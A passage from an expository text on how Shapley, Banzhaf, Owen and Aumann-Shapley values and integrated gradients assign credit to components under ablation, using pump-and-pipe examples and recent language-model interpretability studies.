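We can separate the pumps again and treat the pipe as two sections in a row, so that losing either section stops the flow. A pump gets the credit only if both sections return before it and the other pump returns after it. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so each pump gets 1/12 and the two sections together get 5/6. We could also count each pump's motor and impeller, the spinning part that moves the water, as separate components.

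| Components listed | Pumps in total | Pipe in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, one pipe | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One pump unit, one pipe | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two pumps, two pipe sections | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Two motors, two impellers, one pipe | 8/15 | 7/15 |

With the last list, the pumps get more credit than the pipe. Every row satisfies all four Shapley axioms, which apply to one list at a time. Efficiency fixes the same total for every list, but no axiom requires a part's share to stay the same from one list to the next.

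The dividends show where the changes come from. Take a set that contains components i and j along with t others. Before a merger, i and j are two of its t + 2 members, so they get 2/(t + 2) of its dividend. Afterwards they are one of t + 1 members and get 1/(t + 1). The merger therefore changes their joint share of that dividend by

−t / ((t + 1)(t + 2))

times the dividend. The pair loses credit from positive dividends that it shares with other components and gains from negative ones. The pumps share a dividend of −1 with the pipe, so t is 1 and they gain 1/6.

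Nothing changes if t is 0, or if i and j have no dividends in common. Besner (2021) proves in *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value* that merging two players without common dividends also leaves every other player's Shapley value unchanged. Two lamps on separate circuits can therefore count as one component or two.

Besner also describes a paradox that the economist John Harsanyi noticed in bargaining, where people who join forces can end up with less than they would have got separately. One explanation is that they trade several "rights to talk" for one. Splitting the pipe has a similar effect, even though pipe sections don't bargain, because the pipe then has two places in the order of restoration instead of one.

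Whether 5/6 is a mistake depends on how the sections fail. If each section wears out independently and at the same rate as a pump, the pipe has a 5/6 chance of being what stops the flow. If the division exists only on the drawing and the pipe fails as a whole, that chance is still 2/3. The Shapley value treats every entry on the list as something that can fail separately, so an investigator who adds an entry is assuming that it can.

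### Neutrality to merging

The game theorist Ehud Lehrer proposed a condition on mergers in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988). Let vᵢⱼ be the game in which component i stands for both i and j, so that the two are always intact or ablated together. Lehrer's condition, called 2-efficiency, is

φᵢ(vᵢⱼ) = φᵢ(v) + φⱼ(v)

The condition requires a merged pair's score to equal the sum of its members' separate scores. Despite its name, it does not fix the sum of all the scores.

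The Banzhaf index satisfies it. In a set of t + 2 components, i and j each get 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ of the dividend, or 1/2ᵗ together. Merging them leaves t + 1 components in the set, and the merged component also gets 1/2ᵗ. The two pumps, with an index of 1/4 each, therefore have an index of 1/2 when merged into the pump unit.

The merger still affects the pipe, whose index falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The pipe makes a difference in three of the four possible states when the pumps are separate, but in only one of the two when they are merged. Comparing the pipe with the pumps would therefore lead to different conclusions before and after the merger, even though the pumps' joint score stays the same.

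The condition also doesn't extend to groups of three or more. Merging the pump unit with the pipe gives a single component with an index of 1, although the three original indices add up to 5/4. The gap can be much larger. If performance depends on all 12 attention heads in a layer being intact, each head's Banzhaf index is 1/2,048. The 12 indices add up to about 0.006, but the layer as one component has an index of 1.

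Lehrer showed that the Banzhaf index is the only rule that satisfies 2-efficiency and gives each member of a two-component system its score alone plus half of the pair's dividend (as restated in Casajus and Takeng, 2024, *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*). The Shapley value divides two-component systems the same way, so the two rules differ only in larger systems.

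The pumps and pipe illustrate the theorem. Merging pumps A and B leaves two components that are both necessary, so the pump unit gets 1/2, and A and B must have had 1/2 between them. Merging pump A with pipe C creates a component that can run the system alone and so gets 1, which means A and C must have had 1 between them. The same holds for B and C. The only scores that satisfy all three equations are 1/4 for each pump and 3/4 for the pipe.

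Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, replaces the condition on two-component systems with the dummy axiom. The Banzhaf index is still the only rule that satisfies all the conditions, although they don't include symmetry or additivity.

We can see how symmetry follows by adding a switch to the flashlight, so that the bulb, battery and switch get x, y and z. Merging the switch into the bulb leaves a two-part flashlight in which the bulb gets x + z. Merging it into the battery leaves the same two-part flashlight, in which the battery gets y + z. These two scores add to 1, because merging the bulb and battery leaves a single component that produces 1 by itself, and the dummy axiom gives it 1. So x + y + 2z = 1. Repeating the argument with the bulb or the battery in the switch's role gives two more equations, and the only solution is 1/4 for each part. The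 bulb and battery of the two-part flashlight therefore get 1/2 each.

This argument depends on the merged component keeping the label of one of its parts. If it got a new label, the two-part flashlights would formally be different games, and a rule could treat them differently. Casajus and Takeng note that this technicality may matter.

The theorem also requires the rule to satisfy both conditions for systems of every finite size. It holds for the class of all games and for the smaller class of superadditive games, in which two groups with no components in common always score at least as much together as the sum of their separate scores. It also holds for the class of superadditive games with scores of only 0 and 1, but not for the class of all games with such scores. Casajus gives a counterexample, a rule that equals the Banzhaf index when the intact system works and gives every component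 zero when it doesn't. This rule satisfies both conditions but differs from the index if, for example, a machine runs only while a faulty part is missing.

Similar results hold when the list of components stays fixed but one component takes over the role of two, leaving the other null. *Collusion properties of values* describes voting bodies in which two members lower their combined Shapley value by such an arrangement, whereas their combined Banzhaf index never changes. Casajus (2014), in *Collusion, quarrel, and the Banzhaf value*, shows that the dummy axiom and neutrality to such arrangements again single out the Banzhaf index. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014), in *Decomposition of the space of TU-games*, add the condition that the number of components must not be two.

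### No rule keeps both the total and the merger

The Banzhaf indices of the pumps and pipe add up to 5/4, so no rule that satisfies the dummy axiom can be both efficient and neutral to pairwise merging. Van den Brink (2009) proves this conflict using only the null-component axiom in *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games*.

Two small machines show the conflict. Suppose a rule satisfies efficiency, neutrality and the null-component axiom. If we merge pump A with the pipe, the merged component can run alone and pump B becomes null, so the merged component gets 1. By neutrality, A and the pipe together had 1 before the merger, which leaves 0 for B. Merging pump B with the pipe shows in the same way that A gets 0. If we instead merge the two pumps, we get a machine with one pump and one pipe, and by neutrality the pump gets 0.

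Suppose a machine has one pump and two parallel pipes, and needs only one of the pipes. By the same reasoning, each pipe gets 0 and the pump gets 1. Merging the pipes gives the same machine with one pump and one pipe, but then the pump gets 1/2, and no rule can give it both scores.

Giving up the null-component axiom removes the conflict. Van den Brink shows that equal division satisfies efficiency and neutrality when the list of players stays fixed, but it also gives credit to components that do nothing. For lesion studies, I think neutrality is the easiest of the three axioms to give up, because it preserves only the combined score of a pair, and investigators usually want to move from a dozen heads to a layer, or from thousands of neurons to a block.

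### Sharing among blocks first

Guillermo Owen proposed another way to handle groups in 1977. The investigator divides the components into blocks and averages only over orders that keep each block together. With the pumps in one block and the pipe in another, four orders remain:

- In A B C and B A C, the pipe starts the flow.
- In C A B, pump A starts it.
- In C B A, pump B starts it.

The Owen values are therefore 1/4 for each pump and 1/2 for the pipe. The pipe got the credit in both excluded orders, A C B and B C A. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) gives the same rule in terms of dividends. The rule splits each set's dividend equally among the blocks with members in that set, then splits each block's part equally among those members. Pump A gets 1/2 from the dividend of AC and −1/4 from the dividend of ABC, which sum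 to 1/4.

Owen's axioms keep efficiency, additivity and the null-component axiom but split symmetry into two conditions. Interchangeable components in the same block get equal shares, and interchangeable blocks get equal totals. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya show that, as with the Shapley value, additivity and the null-component axiom can be replaced by the requirement that a component's share depend only on its own marginal contributions.

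A block's total equals its Shapley value in the game where each block is one component. Adding parts to a block therefore cannot change how much credit the other blocks get. With nine pumps in one block, the pumps get 1/2 in total and 1/18 each, compared with 1/10 and 1/90 under the Shapley value. If the pipe is split into two sections in the same block, the sections still get 1/2 in total.

But the investigator now has to choose the blocks, and this choice can change the shares as much as the choice of components did.

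| Blocks | Pump A | Pump B | Pipe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each component alone | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| A with B; C alone | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A with C; B alone | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| B with C; A alone | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Pump B gets nothing when A and the pipe form a block, because that block already runs without B. The two pumps play identical roles in v, but neither of Owen's symmetry conditions requires them to get equal shares when they are in different blocks. Putting everything into one block doesn't avoid the choice either. Wiese (2010) points out in *Applied cooperative game theory* that this gives the same values as keeping every component separate.

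In economics, the players' own preferences can determine how they are grouped into blocks. He and colleagues justify blocks on the grounds that some players prefer to cooperate with one another because of common interests, such as a group of manufacturers facing a group of sellers. Pumps have no preferences, so the reason for a block has to come from the machine or from the investigator's purpose. Grouping pumps A and B has a physical basis if they share a housing that a mechanic replaces as one piece. If an analyst groups attention heads by layer only because the software numbers them that way, the Owen values depend on that numbering scheme.

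### A copied variable

The choice of what counts as one component can be hidden in a data set. In the earlier example of a copied variable, Kumar and colleagues define a second model that leaves out the copy and uses the original in its place. The two models give identical outputs on every case that can occur in the data, but their Shapley shares differ because the model with the copy has three players and the other has two.

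Suppose a lender's model rates an applicant 12 points above average, and we can predict the rating only if we know both the applicant's income and sex. With these two features as players, the Shapley value gives each 6 points. If we add a field that duplicates sex under another name, income's share rises to 8, while sex and its copy get 2 each. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore give different results, depending on whether the auditor counts the harmless-looking copy as a separate feature.

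This example has the same structure as the pumps and the pipe, so the other rules behave as before. The Banzhaf index gives sex and its copy 3 each, which preserves their total of 6, but income's share rises from 6 to 9. Owen values with sex and its copy in one block keep the block's total and income's share at 6 each. For an audit of how much sex affects ratings, treating the two fields as one block seems right, because the second field adds no information. But an auditor can form the block only after discovering that the fields match, and real proxies rarely match exactly.

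### From neurons to layers

In a language model, an investigator can ablate single connections, neurons, attention heads or whole layers. The merging results apply directly to heads within an attention layer and to neurons within an MLP block, because each smaller part belongs to exactly one larger part. But a connection belongs to the neurons at both of its ends, so a neuron's share isn't the score of a merged set of connections that belong to it alone. In the Space Invaders network, cutting neuron 0's connections and silencing the neuron were overlapping experiments, not finer and coarser versions of the same experiment.

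Recent studies of language models compare ablation effects or gradient-based scores across levels rather than Shapley values, but the same joint effects appear. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) examined transformers on reversing and sorting sequences. Ablating a group of early components together did 14 times as much damage as the individual ablations predicted. Like a pair of redundant pumps, these components looked unimportant only as long as the others remained.

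Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found a different problem at the level of neurons, which is that the effect of removing just one can be too small to measure reliably. One of the models tested, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, has 250,880 neurons in its MLP blocks. Mishra measured how much worse the model predicted its own reasoning text when neurons were missing. The median effect of removing one neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the smallest change the measurement could reliably detect.

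To test whether the rankings were reproducible, Mishra computed them separately on two halves of the data. The rank correlation between the two halves was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. Mishra then removed each of 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect with the sum of its members' separate effects. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, but removing the whole group made predictions worse in 90 percent of cases.

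Mishra concludes that the neurons' effects cancel one another. That may be right, but the individual effects are too small to measure reliably, and a small bias shared by the 100 measurements could also make the sum negative in every group. There is stronger evidence that single-neuron rankings aren't reproducible. Heads avoid this problem because each one carries 128 numbers, and removing it has an effect large enough to measure.

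Circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a task, can also be compared between levels. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models, first from heads and whole MLP blocks and then from individual MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10 percent of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept in at least half of its examples.

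| Result with their main scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that are in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the ablated circuit is the task's own | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

At the coarse level, the circuits were consistent across examples, but ablating a task's own circuit did little more damage than ablating another task's. At the neuron level, the circuits were specific to their tasks but captured few of the units that mattered in any one example. Li and Subramani conclude that claims about a circuit depend heavily on the level of granularity.

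But their two levels differ in more than size, because the neuron-level circuits leave out attention heads. Removing the neuron-level circuit for the task of completing a sentence with the correct name had no effect on accuracy, which is unsurprising if the task depends mostly on attention heads. The circuits also varied with the scoring method. Two methods applied to the same task at the coarse level produced circuits with an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. The main method's circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

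When Li and Subramani used learned features instead of neurons as the components in Gemma-2-2B, the circuits were about as task-specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. The features, each of which can spread over many neurons, came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe the model's activity using few active units at a time.

Analyses at different levels sometimes identify the same region of a network. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studied how often a model follows a familiar name after the experimenter swaps the names. No single head was responsible, although removing any one of 21 heads changed the measured preference by more than one logit. Ablating all the heads in a layer identified the same region, with the largest effect in layer 12, where the rate fell from 66.9 to 54.7 percent. This agreement helps decide where to look next, but it doesn't determine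 how much credit each head should get.

### Reasons to prefer one grain

One possible standard is to count something as a component only if an experimenter can intervene on it independently. If two neurons share a switch that the experimenter can't bypass, separate shares for them would depend on coalitions that nobody can test. Measurement also limits how finely a system can be divided, as with Mishra's single neurons, though a larger data set or more precise arithmetic might allow finer divisions. These limits rule out some lists of components, but an experimenter can usually still intervene on heads, layers and many groups in between.

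Modular structure would provide a stronger reason. Suppose performance is a sum of contributions, each depending on only one block of components. Additivity, efficiency and the null-component axiom then imply that each block's total Shapley credit equals its contribution, however finely the investigator divides the block. The investigator can test for this structure by ablating blocks in combination and checking whether their effects add up. But if they do, each block's total also equals the loss from removing that block from the intact system, so the investigator doesn't need the Shapley value to find it.

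The pumps and the pipe fail this test because the flow needs both. Modularity can also depend on the scale of measurement, as with the two genes whose effects on survival were additive only on a logarithmic scale.

The structure can also come from the system's wiring. *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality in Cooperative Games and Networks* (van den Brink, 2012) shows that efficiency, neutrality and the null-component axiom are compatible if the communication network has no cycles and only connected groups can cooperate. In one family of such rules, the analyst picks a root, and each component gets what its branch achieves minus what the smaller branches below it achieve alone. If the pumps connect only through the pipe, every choice of root gives the pipe 1 and the pumps 0, so these rules, like single lesions, give the pumps no credit for backing each other up. Most neural networks wouldn't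 meet the no-cycles condition anyway, because they have many parallel routes.

The decision that the shares will inform is often the best guide to what should count as one component. A mechanic who can replace only whole pumps doesn't need separate shares for the motor and the impeller, but a workshop that stocks both parts does. Mishra pruned whole attention heads partly because removing them saves computation in a way that hardware can use. The decision makes one list of components more useful than another, but it doesn't make that list the true list of the machine's parts.

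When no decision settles how finely to divide the system, an investigator can calculate the shares for several plausible lists of components and see which comparisons hold. In two of the four lists at the start of this section, the pipe does not get more credit than both pumps together, but it gets more than either pump in every one of those lists that keeps the pumps separate. Even this second comparison would fail if each pump consisted of four necessary parts, all listed separately, because each pump would then get 16/45 in total and the pipe only 13/45.

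## What happens when damage comes in degrees?

An on-off experiment tests each part of a system in only two conditions, intact or fully ablated, no matter how finely the system is divided. But real parts often wear down without failing completely, as when a worn pump runs at half speed. An experimenter can also halve the output of an attention head as easily as delete it.

Suppose each component has a level between 0 (fully ablated) and 1 (intact), and f is the performance at any combination of levels. The value function v gives the performance only when every level is 0 or 1, so very different systems can have the same v. For example, suppose light enters a box through a window, reflects off a mirror and leaves through the same window. If the mirror reflects a fraction a of the light and the window lets through a fraction b each way, the output is ab². An on-off experiment gives the same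 results for the box as for the flashlight, so each part gets a Shapley value of 1/2. But halving a only halves the output, while halving b cuts it to a quarter because the light passes through the window twice.

### Restoring everything together

The Aumann-Shapley value starts with every component at its baseline level and raises them all together at the same rate. Each component gets the sum of its marginal effects along the way. With levels running from 0 to 1, the share of component i is

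ASᵢ(f) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(t, t, …, t) dt

where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of f with respect to the level of i, with the other levels held fixed. The rule satisfies efficiency.

In the box, the mirror's slope is b², which equals t² on this line and adds up to 1/3. The window's slope is 2ab, which equals 2t² and adds up to 2/3. The window gets twice as much because the light passes through it twice. If the light instead came in through one window and left through another, the ordinary Shapley value would also give the mirror 1/3.

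Suppose each pump can fill the pipe alone, and two pumps at partial speed add their flows until the pipe is full. The output is then c · min(1, a + b), which matches the original machine whenever every part is either intact or fully ablated. Each pump's slope is t until the levels reach 1/2 and zero after that, because two pumps at half speed fill the pipe. Each pump therefore gets 1/8, and the pipe gets the remaining 3/4.

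| Output | On-off Shapley value | Aumann-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| ab² | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| c · min(1, a + b) | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/8, 1/8, 3/4 |
| 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The earlier multilinear extension, c(a + b − ab), gave the pumps 1/6 each because it treated each component's level as the probability that the component works. Two pumps that each run half the time, independently, leave the pipe dry a quarter of the time, whereas two pumps that always run at half speed never leave it dry. An investigator therefore has to know whether a half-damaged component works half the time or always works at half capacity.

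In the last row, either of two components is enough. At the intact state the slope for each is zero, so changing one component slightly has no effect on the outcome, and neither does removing it alone. Along the line, the slope for each is 1 − t. It falls from 1, when the other component is absent, to 0, when the other is fully restored, for a total of 1/2. The two rules agree here because each level enters the formula only to the first power.

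*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a more extreme version of the box example, in which one variable enters a product to the hundredth power and the other to the first. The straight-line method attributes 100/101 of the output to the first variable and 1/101 to the second. The on-off Shapley value attributes half to each, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call naive. That criticism holds for partial damage, but the equal split correctly describes complete loss, because losing either variable completely reduces the output to zero.

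### Many small players

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, which studies games with so many players that no single player matters. If a huge crowd of buyers and sellers arrives in random order, the group already present is nearly always a scaled-down copy of the whole crowd. A newcomer's expected marginal contribution is therefore what the newcomer adds to such a copy, averaged over the copy's possible sizes.

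Sundararajan and Najmi describe a method that divides every variable into m equal steps, treats each step as a separate player and calculates ordinary Shapley values. As m grows, the paths produced by random orders of the steps cluster more tightly around the straight line. For the mirror in the box, the share is (2m + 1)/(6m), which falls from 1/2 with one step to 5/12 with two, 0.35 with ten and 0.335 with a hundred.

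Economists use the same rule to set prices. If f is the cost of meeting several customers' demands, the Aumann-Shapley price of a unit is its average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the function is the cube of the sum of two variables, which have values of 5 and 1, so the total is 216. If these are two customers' demands for the same good, the Aumann-Shapley shares are 180 and 36, so both customers pay 36 per unit. The on-off Shapley shares are 170 and 46, so the larger customer pays 34 per unit and the smaller one pays 46. The on-off rule gets 46 by averaging the cost of adding the smaller customer's single unit first, which is 1, and the cost of adding it after all five of the other customer's units, which is 91.

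### What singles out the straight line

The straight line is one of many routes from the ablated system to the intact one. If γ(t) lists the levels at time t, the path method for that route gives component i

∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which i's level is changing. Restoring components fully, one after another, is also a path, which runs along the edges of the cube of possible levels. The Shapley value averages n! such paths, while the Aumann-Shapley value follows the cube's diagonal.

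All path methods satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null-component axiom. Eric Friedman proved a converse for cost sharing in 2004, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) restates. If costs are smooth and never fall as demand rises, and no share may be negative, then the rules that satisfy the three axioms are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never lower any level. This is the graded counterpart of the earlier result about random-order values.

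In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied the Aumann-Shapley formula to a neural network's inputs, starting from a baseline such as a black image. They designed this method, called integrated gradients, to avoid two faults in other methods. Methods that use the slope only at the actual input miss any effect that has levelled off. If an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the slope at an input of 2 is zero, although the input caused the whole rise. Other methods pass credit back layer by layer and can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function.

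They made two claims of uniqueness, and both needed correction. The first was that only path methods satisfy efficiency, linearity (additivity plus proportional scaling), the null-component axiom and independence from how the network is built. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that Friedman's theorem doesn't directly apply to networks, because a network's output can fall as an input rises and the shares attributed to inputs can be negative. In this setting, methods using paths that double back also satisfy the axioms, though Friedman's theorem excludes them.

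A path that doubles back can give the battery a negative share of the flashlight's output, ab. Suppose the path raises the battery to 1, then the bulb to 1, lowers the battery to 0, then the bulb to 0, and finally raises the battery and then the bulb to 1 again. The bulb earns 1 on each of its two rises, and the battery loses 1 when it falls, so the bulb's share is 2 and the battery's is −1. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such rules with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no component may get a negative share if raising a level never lowers performance. With that axiom, Friedman's result holds for smooth networks, and they extend it to most networks with kinks.

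The second claim was that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable variables alike. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) exposed a gap in this claim, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain. The symmetry condition applies only when two variables share the same baseline and the same final value, so it doesn't restrict the path when either differs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap for paths on which no level reverses by requiring that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the shares unchanged. Every variable can then be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Components with levels from 0 to 1 already share a baseline and a final value, so symmetry selects the straight line from among single paths.

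Symmetry still doesn't exclude averages of several paths. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) repeats the point. The on-off Shapley value is one such average, so choosing between the two rules takes a further axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that either of two will do, alongside suitable versions of the usual ones:

- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the variables and the baseline is zero, the shares are proportional to the variables' values.
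- Symmetric monotonicity: if one variable's slope is never greater than another's, even in a different function, its share per unit of change is not greater either.

The two customers show why the on-off rule fails both. It charges them 34 and 46 per unit, although their slopes are identical everywhere. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems, at first glance, to suit cost sharing better than machine learning, and they doubt that any single method is best. A 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cautions that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. That is too strong for the last two results, which compare the straight line with attribution methods in general, but all the proofs do take the baseline as given.

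### Scoring neurons and connections

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 slope calculations usually bring the sum of the shares within 5 percent of the right total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each calculation covers every input at once, whereas sampling a single order for the Shapley value of a 100-by-100 image takes 10,000 runs of the network. The method also revealed a design fault in a chemistry network. Atoms with different neighbors were getting identical shares because the network was not fully combining information about atoms and their bonds.

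To score internal neurons, researchers can move the input along the straight line and track the neurons' activity. A neuron's conductance is the sum, along the line, of each small change in its activity multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to that activity. The conductances of a layer's neurons add up to the total change in output if all the information passes through that layer. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is a path method in the neurons' activity, but the path is usually curved and can double back.

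Conductance can give a neuron a negative score even when the neuron is inactive at both ends of the path and raising its activity never lowers the output. Suppose that as t goes from 0 to 1, one neuron's activity is t and another's is 4t(1 − t), which rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0. The output is the first activity times (1 + the second activity). The conductances are 5/3 and −2/3, which correctly add up to 1, the total change in output. The second neuron's score is negative because its activity rises while the first neuron's is low and falls while the first neuron's is high.

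Many studies of language models use a shortcut that multiplies a component's total change in activity by its average slope. In the example, this gives 5/3 and 0, so efficiency fails. A similar formula scores a connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the average slope at the receiving component.

Conductance can still be a useful guide to which neurons matter. Lundstrom and colleagues ranked the neurons in two layers of ResNet-152, an image classifier, and set them to zero in different orders. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked neurons first quickly destroyed accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked first generally preserved it better than random removal. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference.

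They also scored neurons by their contribution to one part of an image, a traffic light with a second light beside it. After they removed the highest-scoring 1 percent of neurons in an early layer, the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. The credit moved to the second light, which acted as a backup, like a spare pump.

### Baselines, routes and unfamiliar states

If a pixel is black in both the image and the baseline, it gets no credit, even if it is part of a blackbird. A component likewise gets no credit if its intact output equals its replacement value, so the earlier questions about ablation methods apply here too. Averaging over several baselines helps, but someone still has to choose them.

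Graded damage also requires choosing a dose scale, which on-off experiments don't. In the box with the mirror, the window's level was the fraction of light it lets through one way. An engineer could just as well record the fraction that remains after both passes, b². On that scale the output is a simple product, and the Aumann-Shapley value gives each part 1/2 instead of 1/3 and 2/3. The axiom about units doesn't prevent this, because it covers conversions like Fahrenheit to Celsius but not squaring. The straight line is easiest to justify when all the components actually weaken together in proportion on a known scale. Each share is then the part of the total decline that comes from that component's wear.

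The straight line also passes through very few states, and none in which a single component has failed and the rest are intact. Suppose a pump can move 3 liters a second, a pipe can carry 1, and the flow is whichever is smaller. As both capacities grow in proportion, the pipe is always the bottleneck, so it gets all the credit and the pump gets none, although removing the pump would stop the flow. The on-off Shapley value gives each part half. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function and say that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Someone who wants more flow should widen the pipe, but someone preparing for breakdowns needs a spare pump as much as a spare pipe.

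If the two capacities are nearly equal, a tiny change in one moves all the credit to the other part. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can be this sensitive in networks with some common units whose response bends sharply. When the capacities are exactly equal, the slope doesn't exist anywhere on the line, so the formula is undefined. A smooth, symmetric approximation to the function would give each part half the credit.

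For images, Sundararajan and Najmi consider the intermediate states an advantage. With a black baseline, the straight line passes through dimmer versions of the same picture, whereas on-off tests mix real pixels with black ones. The advantage is less clear for internal components, since training never puts a network in a state where all its attention heads run at half strength. Slopes can also fluctuate sharply along the line, which makes the shares noisy. Researchers have tried averaging the shares over noisy copies of the input, or bending the path to avoid the noisy regions, but a bent path no longer satisfies the axioms that singled out the straight one.

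### Comparison with learned masks

Another approach is to learn which components to keep. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives each component a score and trains the scores by gradient descent. At each step, the method picks a random number k of components to keep. It then assigns each component a level between 0 and 1, so that the levels add up to k and higher-scoring components are closer to 1. A component at level 1 keeps its original output, one at level 0 takes its output from a second prompt with a different answer, and one in between blends the two. The method then adjusts the scores to favor the original answer. Because k varies, it learns a ranking in which each smaller set of components is contained in the next larger one.

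The method starts out close to integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that, under plain gradient descent, the expected first update is proportional to a version of the straight-line formula, apart from a small error. This version weights each point t on the line by 6t(1 − t), which favors the middle, and subtracts the average score from each component's score. For c · min(1, a + b), the weighted scores would be 5/32 for each pump and 13/16 for the pipe, or about −0.22, −0.22 and 0.44 after subtracting the average. As training continues, promising components get higher levels than the others, so the method moves off the line and tests states that integrated gradients never evaluates.

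Arora and colleagues compared the methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of model and task. The models are GPT-2-small and three newer ones with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks are the sentences with two names, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. For each circuit size, the test keeps the top-ranked components intact and fully replaces the rest. It then measures the right answer's lead over the other prompt's answer, scaled so that the intact model scores 1 and the fully replaced one scores 0. The benchmark's main metric, CPR, is the area under the curve of this score against circuit size, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the network.

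On the benchmark's secret test set, the learned ranking of connections averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the next best entry. On the public test set, the learned rankings beat integrated gradients with 10 steps in all 12 combinations. The average gain was 0.77 for heads and MLP blocks and 4.83 for connections.

An area well above 1 means that many of the partial networks favored the right answer more strongly than the intact model did. Leaving out components that oppose the right answer, such as the suppressing heads in the Pythia models, can produce this result. The metric therefore rewards strengthening the behavior as well as reproducing it. It also favors the method of Arora and colleagues, who trained their scores to increase the right answer's lead. They note that large circuits dominate CPR and that a random ranking scores about 0.25, so they add a second metric, compactness, which measures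 how often small circuits still prefer the right answer. The results below are averages for heads and MLP blocks on the validation set.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Node Pruning, an earlier mask method | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Differentiable binary masking, another earlier one | 1.48 | 0.31 |
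| Matryoshka attribution with learning switched off | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Without training, the new method performs almost the same as integrated gradients, so nearly all of its gain in CPR comes from the training. Compactness hardly improves. For connections, integrated gradients does better on compactness, at about 0.94 against 0.83, though sampling small values of k more often closes most of the gap. Integrated gradients improves more when the number of steps rises from 5 to 10 than when true conductance replaces the shortcut. True conductance with 5 steps scores 0.83 on CPR.

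The public test results also include two simpler rankings. The first, made by replacing one component at a time in the intact model, trailed the learned ranking by 0.92, slightly more than integrated gradients did. The second, made by restoring one component at a time to the fully replaced model, trailed by 1.78, about as much as a random ranking. The second result would be expected if most components, like the pumps and the pipe, achieve little until others are working.

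Integrated gradients also scored lower than a faster method in tests on input words. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) trace credit back through a language model in a single backward pass. They removed the top-ranked words, or kept only those, and combined the effects on the right answer's probability into one score. On factual prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method scored 28.1 and integrated gradients 14.6. On movie reviews, the scores were 30.2 and 11.1. Like the benchmark for components, these tests involve only complete removal, so they don't measure how well a method predicts the effects of partial damage.

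Matryoshka attribution does not produce shares. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the mask unchanged, so the scores don't have to add up to the network's performance. Arora and colleagues see this as an advantage. They cite a 2024 theorem by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that methods satisfying both efficiency and linearity can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes.

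## Which rule fits pruning, repair and localization?

Matryoshka attribution can do without shares because its users only want to know which components to keep. Ablation experiments can also help a mechanic get a broken machine running again, or a neurologist find the part of the brain that moves the left arm. All of these people could work from the same table of coalition scores, but they need different numbers from it.

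### Three tasks, three quantities

Pruning means removing components to save memory, computation or money. If someone removes the set R, the cost is

L(R) = v(N) − v(N without R)

and the task is to find the cheapest set among those that save enough.

Repair starts from a damaged system in which only the components in S still work. The gain from restoring a component is its marginal contribution to that one coalition.

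Localization means finding which components carry out a function, so its answer is a list of components rather than an amount. The coalition scores provide part of the answer because they show which components ever affect the function.

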